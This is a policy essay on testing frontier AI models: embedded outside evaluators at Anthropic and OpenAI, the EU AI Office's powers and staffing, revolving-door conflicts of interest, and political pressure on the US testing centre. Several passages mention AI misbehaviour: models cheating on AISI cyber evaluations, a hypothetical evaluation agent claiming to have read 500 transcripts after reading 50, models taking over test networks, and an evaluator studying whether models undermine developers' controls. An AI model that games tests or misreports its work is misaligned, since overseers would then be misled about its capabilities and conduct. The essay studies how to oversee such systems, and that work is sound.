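Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only a finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. These tests also reveal little about a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors all the agents it uses internally.

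In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give evaluators access like its own employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave six METR staff equipment, workspace and access to internal tools.

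*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions, as it did in METR's November report. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations with narrower tasks.

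| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
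| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; publishes some findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on each request for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish any results about such models.

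Apollo's terms bar it from publishing what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research treats the right to publicly explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the deal.

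Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. OpenAI let these organisations in voluntarily, as Mowshowitz points out, but nobody outside the company could hold it to Altman's promise.

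### What the law adds

The AI Office can demand access as deep as an employee's without the company's consent, and it chooses the questions itself.

The Office can also do more with secret evidence. An evaluator has influence mainly through its public report, so when a company removes evidence from that report, readers have to take the conclusion on trust. The Office must protect business secrets too, and might publish no more than METR did. But it can act on unpublished evidence by ordering a company to change its safeguards, and it can defend that order in court.

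But the evaluators currently have some advantages over the Office. They can examine models still in training if the company consents, whereas some lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers tests at that stage. METR has had people inside Anthropic since October. As of early December, the Office had only requested information.

The Code of Practice requires providers to use qualified outside evaluators and pass any available reports to the Office, so the Office can use the evaluators' work too. Fortune (2026) reported in January that providers of models that could pose systemic risks must give these evaluators free access.

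The Office could also ask for whatever the public versions leave out. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If those findings concern one of OpenAI's duties under the AI Act, the Office could probably demand them from the company under Article 91. A specialist would first have to read the public report closely enough to work out what was missing.

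### Relying mainly on outsiders

The case for leaving most of the checking to outside organisations is that they can set their own salaries, hire people of any nationality and reuse tests they have already built. They can also compare companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning.

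Some American legislators want to build oversight around such organisations. Fathom, a group that promotes the idea, describes a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Under the bill, the US centre would license "independent verification organisations" to oversee frontier models. An August 2026 article in Fortune argued for a similar bill, the FRONTIER Act, on the grounds that it would create a market for verification and draw engineers into the field.

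For now, the field is very small. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, SecureBio works for the AI Office, the US centre and Anthropic, and FAR.AI works on two of the AI Office's six lots. A regulator that wants an evaluator with no ties to the company being assessed may not find one.

Evaluators also depend on the companies even when the companies don't pay them. There are only a few frontier developers, so an evaluator that lost the goodwill of one would lose much of what it exists to study. The US telecommunications policy agency NTIA (2024) recorded concerns that auditors can become captured by the companies that hire them. Gyges points out that METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. An evaluator might also agree to be bought by a developer. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion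 and that Goodfire turned it down.

These organisations are also not accountable to the public. METR's reputation would suffer if it wrongly judged a model to be safe, but no parliament could question a minister about the mistake.

### A clearinghouse for evaluators

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse to stop AI companies from choosing their own auditors. The clearinghouse would accredit auditing organisations, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. The proposal compares this with financial auditing, in which an independent board under government oversight accredits the auditors. It favours private auditors over a government testing agency partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have limited the independence and expertise of federal agencies.

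Neutral assignment would improve on the present arrangements by giving evaluators much less reason to please a company to win more work. It would do less to relieve the shortage of evaluators, at least until steady fees attracted more organisations. If six organisations were qualified but four were excluded because they had recently worked for the company, the clearinghouse would have only two to choose from.

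Because the fees are voluntary, the company with the most to hide could decline to pay. A compulsory fee would solve that, though it would need more political support. Tech Policy Press published a related plan to pay independent assessors from a fund and to define who qualifies and which methods they may use.

The clearinghouse would also need staff who could recognise a poor audit, or accreditation would mean little. The European Commission faces the same difficulty, because it has promised criteria for outside evaluators under the Code of Practice. Both approaches still need government specialists to assess evaluators as well as models.

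### What an office can buy

On this evidence, a regulator can safely buy tests, test software, expert grading, experiments with volunteers, briefings on new models and second opinions, because it can describe each of these in a contract and check what it receives. It should decide for itself which risks to examine, how much risk is too much, whether a result is sound, and what to do about it.

The AI Office's tender comes closest to crossing this line on thresholds, because the contractors produce the thresholds in workshops with the Office. Suppose they propose treating a model as dangerous if it doubles the share of novices who complete a risky laboratory task, from 5% to 10%. A study would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With 40 in each group, two people would be expected to succeed without the model and four with it, a difference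 that could easily be due to chance.

A contractor can recruit the volunteers and run the study, but someone at the Office has to notice if the study is too small and be able to explain to a court why the threshold was a doubling rather than a tripling.

The Office also must be able to continue the work when a contract ends. Technopolis's project runs until the end of 2028, and a case that relies on its tests could still be in court years later. The Office should insist on receiving the code, the data and the full records, and have its own staff run each test at least once while the contractors are available to answer questions.

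## Keeping technical staff independent of companies and politics

Government specialists can lose their independence to the companies they test or to the politicians they work for. In the invented Halden case, Halden's model broke into a simulated network in 38 of 200 runs. Halden might influence how a specialist reports that figure if the specialist owns Halden shares or could get a job there. A minister might influence the report by threatening the specialist's post or budget.

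Politicians have a legitimate say in how to respond to a finding. They may decide that a fine would be disproportionate, or that the office should spend next year on chemical risks instead, and a parliament can hold them to account for those decisions. But they should not be able to change a result from 38 to 20, or suppress it because it embarrasses someone. Staff are independent in this sense if nobody with a stake in a finding can reward or punish them for it.

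A tester is independent if they don't gain from the result of a test, whatever their opinions about AI. One tester may believe that frontier AI could kill millions of people while a colleague thinks the danger is mostly hype, and both can be independent. A tester who has no opinion about AI but owns €400,000 of shares in a developer is not independent.

### Two views of the revolving door

Very few organisations train frontier models, so the people who know these models best have usually worked for a developer or could soon do so. A government AI office needs these people for much of its expertise, but hiring them creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator gradually comes to serve the interests of those it regulates.

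Economists call movement between regulators and industry the revolving door, and they have two main hypotheses about it. The "quid pro quo" hypothesis is that staff are lenient toward companies that might hire them. The "regulatory schooling" hypothesis is that companies hire former regulators for what they know, so staff improve their job prospects by mastering difficult rules and enforcing them well. For example, an evaluator who finds a flaw that a company's own testers missed gives that company a good reason to hire them.

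Companies value former regulators, but not necessarily because they expect favours from the regulator. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* examined American financial firms that hired former staff of bodies such as the Federal Reserve between 2001 and 2015. On the day a firm announced such a hire, its shares rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry. Investors may have expected favours, but they may instead have expected the firm to be better run, which would also have raised its share price.

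### Patent examiners and bank regulators

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) has better evidence because it uses data on individual decisions. Examiners at the US patent office decide whether to grant patents, and many later join the law firms that file applications for inventors. The paper links just over a million applications, decided between 2001 and 2016, to the examiner, the filing firm, and any firm that later hired the examiner. The office assigns applications within each technical field more or less at random, so examiners could not pick easy cases from their favourite firms.

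Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to law firms that later hired them, or about 9 to 12 extra patents per 100 applications. The difference remained when the researchers compared the same examiner's decisions on different firms, so it does not just reflect lenient examiners moving to law firms.

Several further results make it less likely that examiners simply came to respect a firm's work, approved more of it for that reason, and later applied for a job there. Examiners who later left were also 6.2% to 11% more generous to other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer. They favoured firms near their old university, where they were more likely to end up working, but examiners who stayed at the patent office did not. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer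 citations from later patents, which suggests that the inventions were weaker.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, reached a more favourable conclusion about bank regulators. They traced the careers of federal and state regulators through publicly available CVs, according to the Hoover Institution. More people both joined and left the regulators when enforcement was intense, although the outflow was significantly smaller. If regulators were trading leniency for jobs, more of them would be expected to leave for banks when enforcement was light. The finding fits the schooling hypothesis, because a bank facing strict enforcement has more use for someone who understands the rules.

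The two studies are compatible. The bank study measures how many people move, so some regulators could have spared a particular bank even though departures were high during strict enforcement. The patent study can detect that kind of favour, but it covers an office where junior staff have great discretion and busy supervisors approve most of their decisions almost automatically.

Both hypotheses can be true of the same people. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite research showing that credit-rating analysts gave slightly higher ratings to companies they later joined. One of those studies also found that these analysts were more accurate overall. A regulator might therefore gain from hiring ambitious people and still need to keep them away from certain cases.

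### How far the findings apply to AI

The temptation is probably greater in AI than in patents. A patent examiner could earn roughly $75,000 to $104,000 a year after two years, and a new patent attorney up to $160,000, but frontier AI companies can pay many times a public salary. Patent examiners could also choose among many law firms, while there are so few frontier developers that a specialist who wants to keep working on the newest models can guess fairly well who their next employer will be.

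The AI Office's six-year limit on contract agents adds to the problem, because even specialists who want to stay permanently have to think about where they will work next.

On the other hand, far more people work on an AI Office case than on a patent application. If a specialist understated Halden's result, a colleague who reran the test might notice. But this protection only exists once a case has been opened. If the specialist reads five sample transcripts and says they look fine, the Office may never ask for the rest, and nobody can appeal against an investigation that was never opened. The Office should therefore have a second specialist read the most important reports at this early stage, when a favour would be easiest to hide.

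The AI Office could not rely on statistics to catch specialists' bias towards future employers later. Suppose specialists normally accept 63% of companies' safety claims, but accept 75% from companies they hope to join. An auditor would need about 230 decisions from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The AI Office will probably make far fewer major decisions than that during a specialist's six years there.

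### Rules on shares and later jobs

The EU Staff Regulations set the main conflict-of-interest rules for the AI Office, and their rules of conduct also apply to contract agents. Under Article 11a, staff may not handle a matter in which they have a personal interest, such as a family or financial one, that could impair their independence. They must tell their employer about any such conflict. They also may not keep or acquire a stake in a company under their institution's authority if the stake is large enough to impair their independence, but the article doesn't set a fixed limit.

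Article 16 requires former staff to tell the Commission about any new job they intend to take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their last three years of work and could conflict with the Commission's legitimate interests, the Commission can forbid it or impose conditions. This rule is weaker than an automatic ban, and its effect depends on how willing officials are to refuse a former colleague.

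UK AISI's staff are civil servants. The Civil Service Management Code requires them to declare any shares or business interests, their own or their close family's, that they could benefit through their official position. Their department can then tell them what to do with the shares. The government's business appointment rules also require some staff to get approval for new jobs for up to two years after leaving. UK AISI's careers page explains visas, security vetting and pensions but does not mention these rules, which matter to an applicant with shares in an AI company.

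Suppose a specialist still owns €400,000 of shares in Halden. If an adverse finding cuts their value by 5%, the specialist loses €20,000, or about four months' basic salary at grade 14 in the AI Office. Taking the specialist off Halden's cases would not solve the problem, because a finding against a rival could raise the value of Halden's shares. Because there are so few developers, the specialist might have to avoid nearly every important case.

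Selling the shares is a cleaner solution, but private companies often restrict sales. An office could give recruits a deadline for selling and have them build test software until then. It should explain these terms before candidates apply, since someone who stands to lose a large sum may prefer to stay at the company.

Strict limits on later jobs have a similar drawback. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that their results do not by themselves justify such limits, which could discourage talented people from joining. The hope of a better job may also make examiners work harder. Seru, one of the economists who studied bank regulators, argued in an article published by PBS that closing the revolving door would be devastating for regulators because they depend on a supply of talented people.

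This is a serious objection in AI, where a specialist's knowledge could be badly out of date after two years away from frontier models. It would probably be better to require staff to report job talks with a provider as soon as the talks begin, and to hand over any case involving that provider or its close rivals. Former staff could also join a company immediately if they did not represent it in dealings with their old colleagues for a year or two.

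### People who share the same assumptions

Conflict-of-interest rules do little to prevent an office's specialists from all sharing the same outlook. AI safety is a small field in which many people have attended the same training programmes, worked at the same organisations and relied on the same donors. Critics worry that an office that recruits mainly from this field will adopt its priorities without examining them.

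The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) described how Jason Matheny, who held senior White House posts in 2021 and 2022, used a little-known law to hire staff who went on to push for policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny and the staff had ties to a non-profit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and some people called this a conflict of interest.

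These links do not prove that anyone acted for the investor's benefit. People who worry about catastrophic risks are more likely to fund such non-profits, work for them and support safety rules, so a shared belief could explain all three. But a group that shares a sincere belief may be slow to notice if it is wrong.

Suppose five reviewers each have a one in five chance of misjudging a model. If their mistakes are independent, a majority of them will be wrong about 6% of the time. If they all rely on the same false assumption, they will be wrong together 20% of the time, and hiring five more people who share that assumption will not help.

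One reply is that most specialised fields are like this. Nuclear inspectors tend to have trained alongside the people who run reactors, and few people would prefer inspectors who had never studied reactors. An office that rejected applicants for taking catastrophic risk seriously would be applying its own political test. Evidence also limits how much staff opinions can distort a result. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the Zero Energy network 12 times out of 12, and an evaluator sceptical of catastrophic risk would have to record the same score as one who was worried about it.

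This reply works better for test results than for the choice of tests. A team convinced that loss of control is the greatest danger may build ten tests for it and none for discrimination, and all ten could give accurate results. Hiring chemists, auditors and social scientists from outside the AI safety field should help, as should publishing the reasons for choosing each year's tests so that people with other priorities can dispute them.

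### Political control of the US centre

The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, describes a shift in emphasis from safety to standards and innovation. An elected government is entitled to change a testing body's priorities, and the renamed body continued to evaluate models. The changes to its leadership and publications in 2026 raise more difficult questions.

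In April the centre got a new director, Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. Accounts of his removal differ. According to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), Burns started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. Officials were reportedly concerned about his time at Anthropic, which had been fighting with the administration for months. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had chosen someone else while Burns was still completing the joining process.

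A director's ties to a company whose models the centre tests are a reasonable concern. But the administration was in a dispute with Anthropic, so outsiders can't easily tell whether officials wanted to protect the centre from the company or punish Burns for having worked there. A published rule for former employees of every developer would have made the officials' motive clearer. It might have required Burns to sell any shares and leave decisions about Anthropic's models to a deputy.

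His replacement, Chris Fall, had mostly worked in public science. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) lists posts at the Energy Department, the Office of Naval Research and the White House, and three years at the research organisation MITRE.

The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials behind the reported June instruction to stop publishing evaluations. The halt was to last until the government had implemented an executive order of 2 June, which moved evaluation towards a classified system run by national-security agencies.

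The centre has good reason to withhold some methods, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals do the same, but it could still publish its conclusions. If it classifies both, researchers outside government cannot check the work, and the public cannot know whether someone softened a finding. The centre still publishes work on Chinese models, so the restriction seems to fall mainly on leading American ones, which gives the public less information about the companies with the most influence in Washington.

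Fall's resignation became public on 20 July, three months after he took over. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director. The centre still had no permanent director as of 8 November, according to ABC News.

The changes in who runs the centre probably matter much more than its change of name in September, which was part of what the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as a new era of "Super Intelligence".

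On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They were to report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration made decisions on AI.

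Two former government officials told the Associated Press in November that the White House arrangement was informal. Critics told the AP that the administration might politicise decisions on matters such as cybersecurity and bioweapons, and that the centre's findings might be changed or muted to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

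Nobody has produced evidence that the White House changed a finding, but the critics still have the stronger case because the centre has lost several safeguards against interference. A permanent director can refuse an improper request, a formal chain of command shows who made it, and a published report lets outsiders check the conclusion against the evidence. An informal request to an acting director about a classified report could leave very little trace.

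### What a statute could protect

The bill that the House science committee approved in June would write the centre into law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. According to Roll Call, the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the 2026 level. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this insufficient and proposed $100 million. He also proposed removing a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. He withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right figures, and the committee's chair promised to work on the funding later.

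After the committee's vote, the bill still needed the approval of the full House, the Senate and the president. Even if it passed, Congress would have to provide the money separately, since authorising $20 million only permits later spending.

A statute could stop an administration from unilaterally abolishing the centre or changing its basic purpose. Protecting its findings would take more specific guarantees, such as a fixed term for the director and a duty to publish results. Courts might strike down limits on firing the director, given the recent Supreme Court decisions on federal agencies. A duty to send every evaluation, including the classified parts, to a congressional committee would probably be safer. The president could still replace the director, but members of both parties would see what the centre had found.

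### The AI Office and AISI

The AI Office has a much firmer legal position. Its main powers come from the AI Act, so the Commission can't abolish them without the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, and the Staff Regulations apply the same rule to staff.

These rules protect the Office from pressure by the French or German government, but they do not make its specialists independent of the commissioners. The Commission also promotes European AI and negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the leading providers are based. It could therefore have political reasons to delay a case that its specialists considered strong.

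A provider that thinks the Commission has been too harsh can go to court, but the public has no equally direct remedy if the Commission is too lenient. The Scientific Panel's alerts help somewhat, but the Commission decides how to respond to them.

AISI has less protection because ministers established it without an act of Parliament. Rost notes that its mandate changed twice in 15 months, leaving bias and discrimination outside its scope. If it lost political support, nothing would replace it, although anyone could still use its open-source test software. Rost rates AISI's resilience as "strained" and that of the EU's arrangements under the AI Act as "adequate". These are one analyst's ratings, but the difference in legal basis supports them.

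AISI's staff have some protection as civil servants. The law requires departments to recruit them on merit through fair and open competition, which makes it harder for ministers to replace a tester they dislike with an ally. Ministers can still cut the institute's budget or tell it to study something else.

UK AISI now lists Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director. It does not say why they left, and senior researchers leave jobs for many ordinary reasons, so their departures are not evidence of political or commercial pressure.

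Companies also have a form of leverage over AISI that they lack over the AI Office, because they can refuse to share their next model. Rost points out that no one has to tell Parliament or the public when this happens. AISI could reduce the pressure without a new law by publishing a yearly list of the models it asked to test and the companies that refused. Refusing would then embarrass a company too, and it would have to weigh that against the embarrassment of a critical report.

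## How many specialists are enough

Arguments about whether the AI Office is big enough usually start from a headcount. Within a few days in July 2026, journalists reported 36, 71 and 145 people. All three numbers were roughly right because each figure covered a different group.

### What each number counts

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) gives the clearest breakdown, from a Commission official: 145 staff in six units, including 34 in Regulation and Compliance and 38 in AI Safety. These two enforcement units therefore have 72 staff, although Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives the total as 71. The earliest count below comes from *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024) by Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act.

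| Date | Who the number counts | Staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Whole AI Office | About 85, some 30 of them on the AI Act | Voss |
| Autumn 2025 | Whole AI Office | Over 125 | Transformer |
| Mid-2026 | Whole AI Office | Over 140 | Pisonero Hernández |
| July 2026 | Whole AI Office | 145 | Soares |
| Mid-2026 | AI Safety unit | Over 40 | Pisonero Hernández |
| July 2026 | AI Safety unit | 36 | Stan |
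| July 2026 | AI Safety unit | 38 | Soares |
| September 2026 | AI Safety unit | About 40 | Uuk |
| July 2026 | AI Safety plus Regulation and Compliance | 71 | Politis |
| During 2027 | Expected openings, mainly in those two units | About 40 | European Commission |
| August 2025 | Whole of AISI | About 250, some 90 of them technical | Transformer |

The figure of 36 covers only part of the enforcement staff, because it leaves out Regulation and Compliance, whose lawyers the Office needs to bring a case. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech article, mistakenly treats it as the number of officials enforcing the Act at EU level.

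Counts of the AI Safety unit's staff range from 36 to over 40. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, gave the highest count in a reply to a member of the Parliament, some weeks before the lower ones. A few people may have left in between, or the counts may treat trainees and seconded experts differently. Virkkunen also said that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That means at least 21 technical people, though perhaps not many who could judge a model's advice on biological viruses.

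According to Soares, the Commission had only proposed the next 38 posts, which depended on the EU's 2027 budget. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) described them as a team that the EU had just rolled out. They are probably much the same jobs as the 40 or so openings in the July call, so adding the two figures would count them twice. If the Commission fills 40 new posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 112 people at the end of 2027. If a tenth of the present staff leave, they will have about 105.

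AISI's total includes many people who do not test models, so its 90 technical staff are the better comparison. By these figures, AISI had two to four times as many technical staff as the AI Safety unit. The AISI count is more than a year old. In its mid-2026 vacancy notice, AISI still called itself the world's largest team working on advanced AI risks but gave no staff count.

It is harder to judge whether CAISSI has enough specialists. Its budget would pay for about 40 people at most, and in November it still had no permanent leader, as Euronews' *Washington's AI safety watchdog left leaderless* (2026) reported.

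### The targets

In May 2024 the Commission planned to employ more than 140 people in the EU AI Office, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*. The Office reached that number about two years later. In 2025 it planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, bringing it to about 160, but it had only 145 in July 2026.

In December 2024 Voss called for far more staff, with over 200 people in the two enforcement units alone by the end of 2025. He wrote that the Commission had promised 80 extra staff for the AI Act a year earlier but seemed to be spreading them across the whole Office. He thought supervising the most advanced models would take most of the new capacity, because it requires expertise in every systemic risk, the market and the law, and because the technology changes quickly.

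The figure of 200 seems to come from the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Virkkunen had promised that team 200 people, and Voss asked for the same ambition on AI. The comparison is a reasonable political argument, but it does not show that the AI work takes 200 people.

His comparison with Britain is weaker. He wrote that one country had five times the EU's capacity for AI oversight, but he was comparing AISI's entire staff, then over 150, with the 30 people in Brussels who worked on the AI Act. AISI had less than twice as many staff as the whole AI Office. That comparison isn't quite fair either, since much of the AI Office promotes the use of AI and AISI has no law to enforce.

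The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. According to Christoph, it found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead. This recommendation is separate from the 160 staff that the whole Office hoped to reach in 2025. The shortfall is larger than the difference between 160 and the present 72, because Regulation and Compliance also works on the Act's other rules.

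In September 2026 AI Founders reported that eight AI safety think tanks and dozens of experts had asked in an open letter for 160 people by 2030. The article argues that 36 officials can enforce the Act only selectively, mostly in response to complaints, and that enforcement would become systematic once the team reached even 80. But the two units together already had close to 80 people, and the Office sent its first questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. The number of staff needed for systematic enforcement depends on whether it means writing to every company or testing every company's model.

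The European Commission has asked for more posts while denying that it is unprepared. On its AI Act help site, it says the Office has established "the structures and competencies" it needs to use its powers. Virkkunen also pointed to support from the cybersecurity agency ENISA. According to Mätzler, the Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after its powers began, so it had at least some capacity to act. In its answer, the Commission does not say how many models it could test in a year or how thoroughly.

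By the autumn of 2026, Voss's complaint had widened. According to Uuk, he said the Commission's working methods did not suit such fast-changing developments. Hiring more people to follow the same procedures would not fix that.

### A workload illustration

A simple calculation shows what a staffing target depends on. The inputs here are invented. If R is the number of major releases a year, A the number of risk areas, and w the person-weeks of testing per area, an office needs

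N = (R × A × w) / 44

full-time evaluators, assuming each works 44 weeks a year. With 48 releases, four risk areas and three person-weeks per area, the work comes to 576 person-weeks, or about 13 evaluators. At ten person-weeks per area it comes to 1,920, or about 44 evaluators.

| Major releases a year | Evaluators at 3 person-weeks per area | Evaluators at 10 person-weeks per area |
|---|---|---|
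| 24 | 7 | 22 |
| 48 | 13 | 44 |
| 96 | 26 | 87 |

In three person-weeks, someone could run existing tests, check a sample of the scores and write up the result. They would have little time to get the best performance from the model, and none to read a long attack in full, which can take one person more than two months.

The calculation also leaves out building the tests. AISI's Zero Energy network took five months, or about 22 weeks, to build. If four people worked on it full-time, that was 88 person-weeks, and building one test of that size in each risk area every year would take eight people. Evaluators also have to read companies' reports, work on investigations, supervise contractors, do research and learn about new models. If all this takes half their time, the office needs about 26 people for the lighter testing of 48 releases and about 87 for the thorough testing.

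On these assumptions, the AI Safety unit, with about 38 people, could manage the lighter version but not the thorough one. Pour Demain's target of 160 enforcement staff, split between the two units as staff are now, would put about 84 people in AI Safety. That makes the target a plausible size for an office that intends to test every major model thoroughly, though the inputs here are invented and different ones would give a different answer.

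The AI Office doesn't have to test every major model, though. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the Office should concentrate its limited staff on the few providers with the most capable models. If it tested 12 releases thoroughly and spent one person-week per area on each of the other 36, the work would fall to 624 person-weeks. That would take about 14 evaluators, or 28 if they spent half their time on other work, which is about as many as the present unit could provide.

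This saving carries a risk, because someone has to pick the 12 models before the thorough tests begin, largely from what the companies report. A model that looks ordinary in those reports would get only a quick check. Dropping risk areas would be a worse way to save time. Touzet suggested starting with cyber risks, but warned against ignoring biological risks and loss of control just because no visible "warning shot" had occurred.

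Yearly averages also understate how many staff are needed in the busiest months. If four companies release models at once and the Office wants thorough results within four weeks, it needs 40 evaluators working on nothing else. An office that staffs for the average will have to delay some of those evaluations while customers are already using the models.

### AI agents as extra staff

AI agents could change how many specialists an office needs. AISI already requires recruits to its Model Transparency team to be able to direct agents, and it counts a record of getting them to do useful work as an advantage for engineers. The team's projects include building agents that audit other models.

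Some of an evaluator's work suits agents well, such as writing test code or making a first pass through the transcripts. Staff should keep other parts, including the choice of threat model and the decision about what a result proves. If agents can take over a share a of the work, and checking what they did takes a fraction c of the time they save, the human work per area falls from w to

w × (1 − a + ac).

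Suppose an area takes ten person-weeks, agents do 60% of that work (a), and checking their work takes one-third of the time people would have needed to do it (c). Six person-weeks then remain, and the 48 releases need about 26 evaluators instead of 44. But if the number of releases doubles over the same period, the office needs about 52 evaluators, more than it did before it had agents. Even if nobody had to check the agents' work, the remaining four person-weeks per area would still require about 17 people for 48 releases.

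Developers are releasing models quickly. Since April 2026, AISI has tested four from OpenAI alone (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra). Companies can also use AI agents to write their safety reports, so the Office may have to read much more about each model.

Checking may also take longer than one-third of the time saved. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and an agent that cheats on a test may also cut corners when it helps to run one. For example, an agent asked to look for cheating in 500 transcripts might read 50 and report on all 500. A supervisor could catch this by hiding a few transcripts with known cheating among the rest, but that takes preparation.

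A regulator has a further problem, because the best agents run on models from the companies it supervises. If it uses Halden's model to analyse Halden's evaluation, the agent may share the blind spots of the model under test. If it uses a rival's model, it may have to send Halden's confidential documents to the rival's servers. It could run an open model on its own computers, but that model would probably be less capable.

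AI agents will probably let a small team test more models, but they make experienced evaluators more valuable. A junior researcher can write test code, but it takes someone more senior to notice when an agent's tidy code measures the wrong thing.

### Do more supervisors change outcomes?

More testing is worth paying for only if it makes companies behave more safely. There isn't yet enough experience of AI enforcement to show whether it does, so the best evidence comes from older kinds of supervision.

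Even there, a simple comparison is misleading because supervisors spend more time on companies that worry them, so close supervision tends to go with high risk even when the supervision helps. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser worked around this problem in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), a study of American banks.

The Federal Reserve supervises banks through 12 regional districts. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser used records of how supervisors spent their time to show that the largest banks in each district got more attention than their size, complexity and risk would predict. A bank's rank depends partly on its neighbours, so a bank with $20 billion in assets might be one of the largest in a district of small banks but rank much lower in a district of much larger banks. The economists matched top-ranked banks with similar banks that ranked lower in their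 own districts, and compared how they performed.

The top-ranked banks held safer loans, had less volatile results and suffered less in industry downturns. They did not grow more slowly or make lower profits, so the extra supervision does not seem to have made them safer simply by holding back their business.

This is good but limited evidence that attention from supervisors can reduce risk. Matching only accounts for differences that researchers can measure, and being one of the biggest banks in a region might affect a bank in other ways, such as by making its managers more protective of its reputation. The three economists also worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises banks itself, though their method does not depend on anyone's opinion of supervisors.

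Applying the result to AI takes more caution. The study measured supervisors' time, so it does not show that an office with more employees would do better, especially if the new hires couldn't assess a model. Bank supervisors also have long experience of loans going bad, and can see fairly soon whether a bank's losses are rising. An AI supervisor may be trying to prevent a disaster that has never happened, using methods a few months old.

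The finding fits Touzet's advice fairly well, because it concerns how much attention each company gets. Thirty-eight people spread over 40 providers is less than one person per provider, while assigning them all to eight providers gives each nearly five. The study can't show how many specialists would be enough, or whether the other 32 providers would take more risks if they were neglected.

### Better measures than headcount

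Headcount is a popular measure because it is easy to collect and compare. Knowing what an office can do with its staff would be more useful.

One measure of whether an office has enough specialists is the share of the most capable models it has tested in each risk area, and how long after release it finished testing them. An office that tested 9 of 12 models for cyber offence but only 2 for biological risk would know to hire specialists in biological risk next, which it could not tell from a total of 11 evaluations.

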